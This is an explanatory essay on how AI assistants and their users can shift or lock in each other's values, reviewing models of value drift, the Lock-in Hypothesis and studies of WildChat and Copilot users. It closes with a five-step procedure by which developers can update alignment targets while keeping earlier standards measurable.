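
These results assume that E is the best set of values to have. Any attachment to earlier values then counts as error. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the total error always rises with α, so under this assumption the best assistant has no influence.

Part of this follows from how the paper models the assistant, which knows only the user's past and can never teach the user anything. Real assistants can teach people things, and the paper itself cites an experiment in which short conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. The equations can't represent this kind of influence, which moves people away from what they used to think.

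The larger problem is that an environment can reward bad values. If every workplace starts to punish candour, people who stop being candid will fit in better, and the model will count this as an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not distinguish adaptive drift from harmful drift. They give the example of eroding human rights, where attachment to earlier preferences might protect people.

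The same equations give the reverse ranking if the original values were right all along and the environment has drifted a distance of 1.0 away from them. Once the lags have settled, users with no AI influence have moved 0.96 in the wrong direction, those with α = 0.1 have moved 0.92, and those with α = 0.5 have moved 0.76, so the strongest influence is now the best.

But this protection only delays the decline. Users with α = 0.5 reach any given point 100 steps later than users with no AI influence, and they decline at the same speed because their assistants keep learning from them. Slowing the decline requires something that does not update. In another extension, the assistant also follows a fixed charter written by the developer. If it weighs the charter as heavily as the user's own values, and α is 0.1, users drift at half the speed of the environment. This halves the loss when the world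 is getting worse, but leaves users further behind every year when the world is improving.

Developers therefore can't use the equations to decide whether to update. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adaptive alignment, in which the assistant's influence weakens and its learning speeds up whenever the user falls behind the environment. This would help people adapt to a change for the better, but it would also release them from their earlier values just when society was abandoning something worth keeping. Somebody outside the system still has to judge whether the change is a loss.

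### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Tianyi Qiu, who also led the work on ProgressGym, and colleagues describe a different mechanism in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their example, 100 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes measurements and tells the system their overall opinion. The system combines the opinions and announces the result. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes their earlier opinions, so they count their own evidence twice. The system then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on in its next announcement.

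The researchers prove that the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

number of people × weight the system gives each person × weight each person gives the system > 1.

A weight of 1 means treating another's opinion as equally reliable to one's own. With 100 people, lock-in can occur if they and the system give each other weights of just over 0.1. But a large number of users does not guarantee lock-in. If the system gave each of the 100 people a weight of only 0.01, the product of the two weights and the number of people could exceed 1 only if people trusted the system more than themselves.

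In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, people keep learning from the world at a constant rate, so they recover from a shock. In the model here, by contrast, their confidence grows until new measurements barely affect their beliefs. The remedy is to keep track of where evidence came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested this with simulated people who repeated an AI system's reports without adding any evidence. Training that made models less sensitive to inherited reports reduced drift and two related errors by 65% to 77% in one family of models and by 79% to 91% in another.

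Both of these are about facts. There is no true number for how frank a friend should be, so a population can't lock in a false one. The population could still become so sure of its present standard that no experience would change it.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a text-based simulation with 100 agents played by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions, then revised their own. On every subject they converged near one end of the scale, and on one the average moved from about the middle to 0.9 out of 1. But the agents were told to trust the authority and had no outside evidence. The extreme endpoints may also reflect the leanings of the one model that played everyone.

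Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations on a free website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. The researchers measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, this variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5. They also examined three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three, but several other measures showed no clear effect for one of them.

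A downturn like this is weak evidence of a loop. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, so newer human training data may not have caused the change. People can also mention a concept without holding a view about it. Someone who asks ten questions about one moral problem may be more open-minded than someone who asks one question about each of ten problems. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

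A fall in variety on WildChat could also come from new users rather than from anyone's narrowing interests. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through six months of 2024. Users as a group changed about three times as much as individuals did, mainly because newcomers arrived with different habits. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat's users resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than its typical ones, and that many WildChat prompts looked automated. But the worst of the automated use came later than the data Qiu and colleagues analysed, and they had already removed almost 98,000 conversations that seemed to follow a template.

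Qiu and colleagues had partly anticipated the point about newcomers by repeating their test within individual heavy users. All six measures of variety declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

A later study of WildChat suggests that a new model can also loosen habits. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that users settle into their own ways of phrasing requests within three to five sessions. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing changed far more than it had just before the move. This finding does not refute the hypothesis, because it concerns wording rather than values and these users chose to switch.

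Experiments give firmer evidence that AI can make people's work more alike. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), people wrote stories and scientific hypotheses with AI. Individual quality rose, but the more people used the same AI agent, the less varied the collection became. More varied agents and more fine-grained interaction helped preserve diversity. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people's ideas became less varied when the model led the work or made suggestions, and more varied when it asked questions. Neither experiment included retraining a model on what people produced, so the results support only the half of the loop in which AI influences people. To test the whole loop, Qiu and colleagues call for randomised trials, perhaps with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

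### An updating procedure

A developer can't wait for those trials before deciding whether to update a target. The five steps below are meant to let the developer update it without losing the earlier standard.

The first is to keep a dated reference set of saved answers and people's judgements of them, and never overwrite it. When standards change, the developer adds a 2030 set beside the 2026 one. The old set should be used only for measurement, because a system trained on it forever would act like the fixed charter in the model, pulling every user towards the standards of 2026. New raters should judge the saved answers before they see the latest ones, because people's standards of quality can shift as they look at a model's output. Zhu and colleagues cite research on this "criteria drift". If new systems score much better on the public part of the set than on the private part, the answers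 have probably leaked into training, and the set is no longer a fair test.

Next, the developer reports every result against both the old and the new standard. The raters of 2026 can't judge the answers of 2030 as they would have in 2026, so the developer must score those answers with a frozen reward model trained only on the raters' 2026 choices. Suppose the developer compares two possible replacements with the current assistant.

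| | Comparisons won by the 2026 standard | Comparisons won by the 2030 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement A | 41% | 62% |
| Replacement B | 54% | 57% |

A developer who saw only the last column would release A. With both columns, B looks safer, since it beats the current assistant by either standard. If A were the only candidate, the developer would need to review the conflict between the two scores. The old score becomes less reliable as new answers grow less like those of 2026. The developer can detect this by training several reward models on different halves of the 2026 choices and checking whether they start to disagree about new answers.

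The third step is to follow a comparison group with little exposure to AI. Suppose the share who prefer frank answers falls from 50% to 40% among heavy users, and from 60% to 57% in the comparison group. The 10-point difference at the start is weak evidence of AI's effect, since Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's most active users already behaved differently in their early conversations. The heavy users' larger fall, by 7 points, is better evidence. The developer should follow the same people throughout and report newcomers separately. The comparison group stops being useful when many of its members take up AI, or when so few remain that a 7-point difference could easily be chance.

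The developer also needs to choose a trigger for review in advance, such as a 5-point shift on any subject. The shift has to be measured from the original date, because a series of 4-point shifts, each measured from the last review, would never set off the trigger. Usage and satisfaction are poor triggers because the trust trap can keep both high. If the developer tests 20 unrelated subjects at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. A threshold of 0.25% for each subject reduces this to about 5%. Someone can test the trigger by planting an artificial shift in a copy of the data. The test fails if the shift raises no alarm or if staff dismiss the alarm out of habit.

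Finally, a named body has to decide whether to adopt the new standard, keep the old one, let users choose, or ask for a trial first. Its members should include people who would lose from each option, and they should not all depend on the product's growth for their pay. Collecting more data will not settle the decision. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, point out that many biases in observed preferences, such as those caused by who agrees to take part, do not shrink as the sample grows. They prefer explicit principles, and corrections after a system is in use, to training on observed preferences beforehand. The body should therefore publish the principle behind each decision and a date for reconsidering it, so that people can challenge the reasoning as well as the result. It should also watch for a pattern in its decisions,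 because approving every shift means the developer is still absorbing losses, while rejecting every shift creates the lock-in the body was supposed to prevent.
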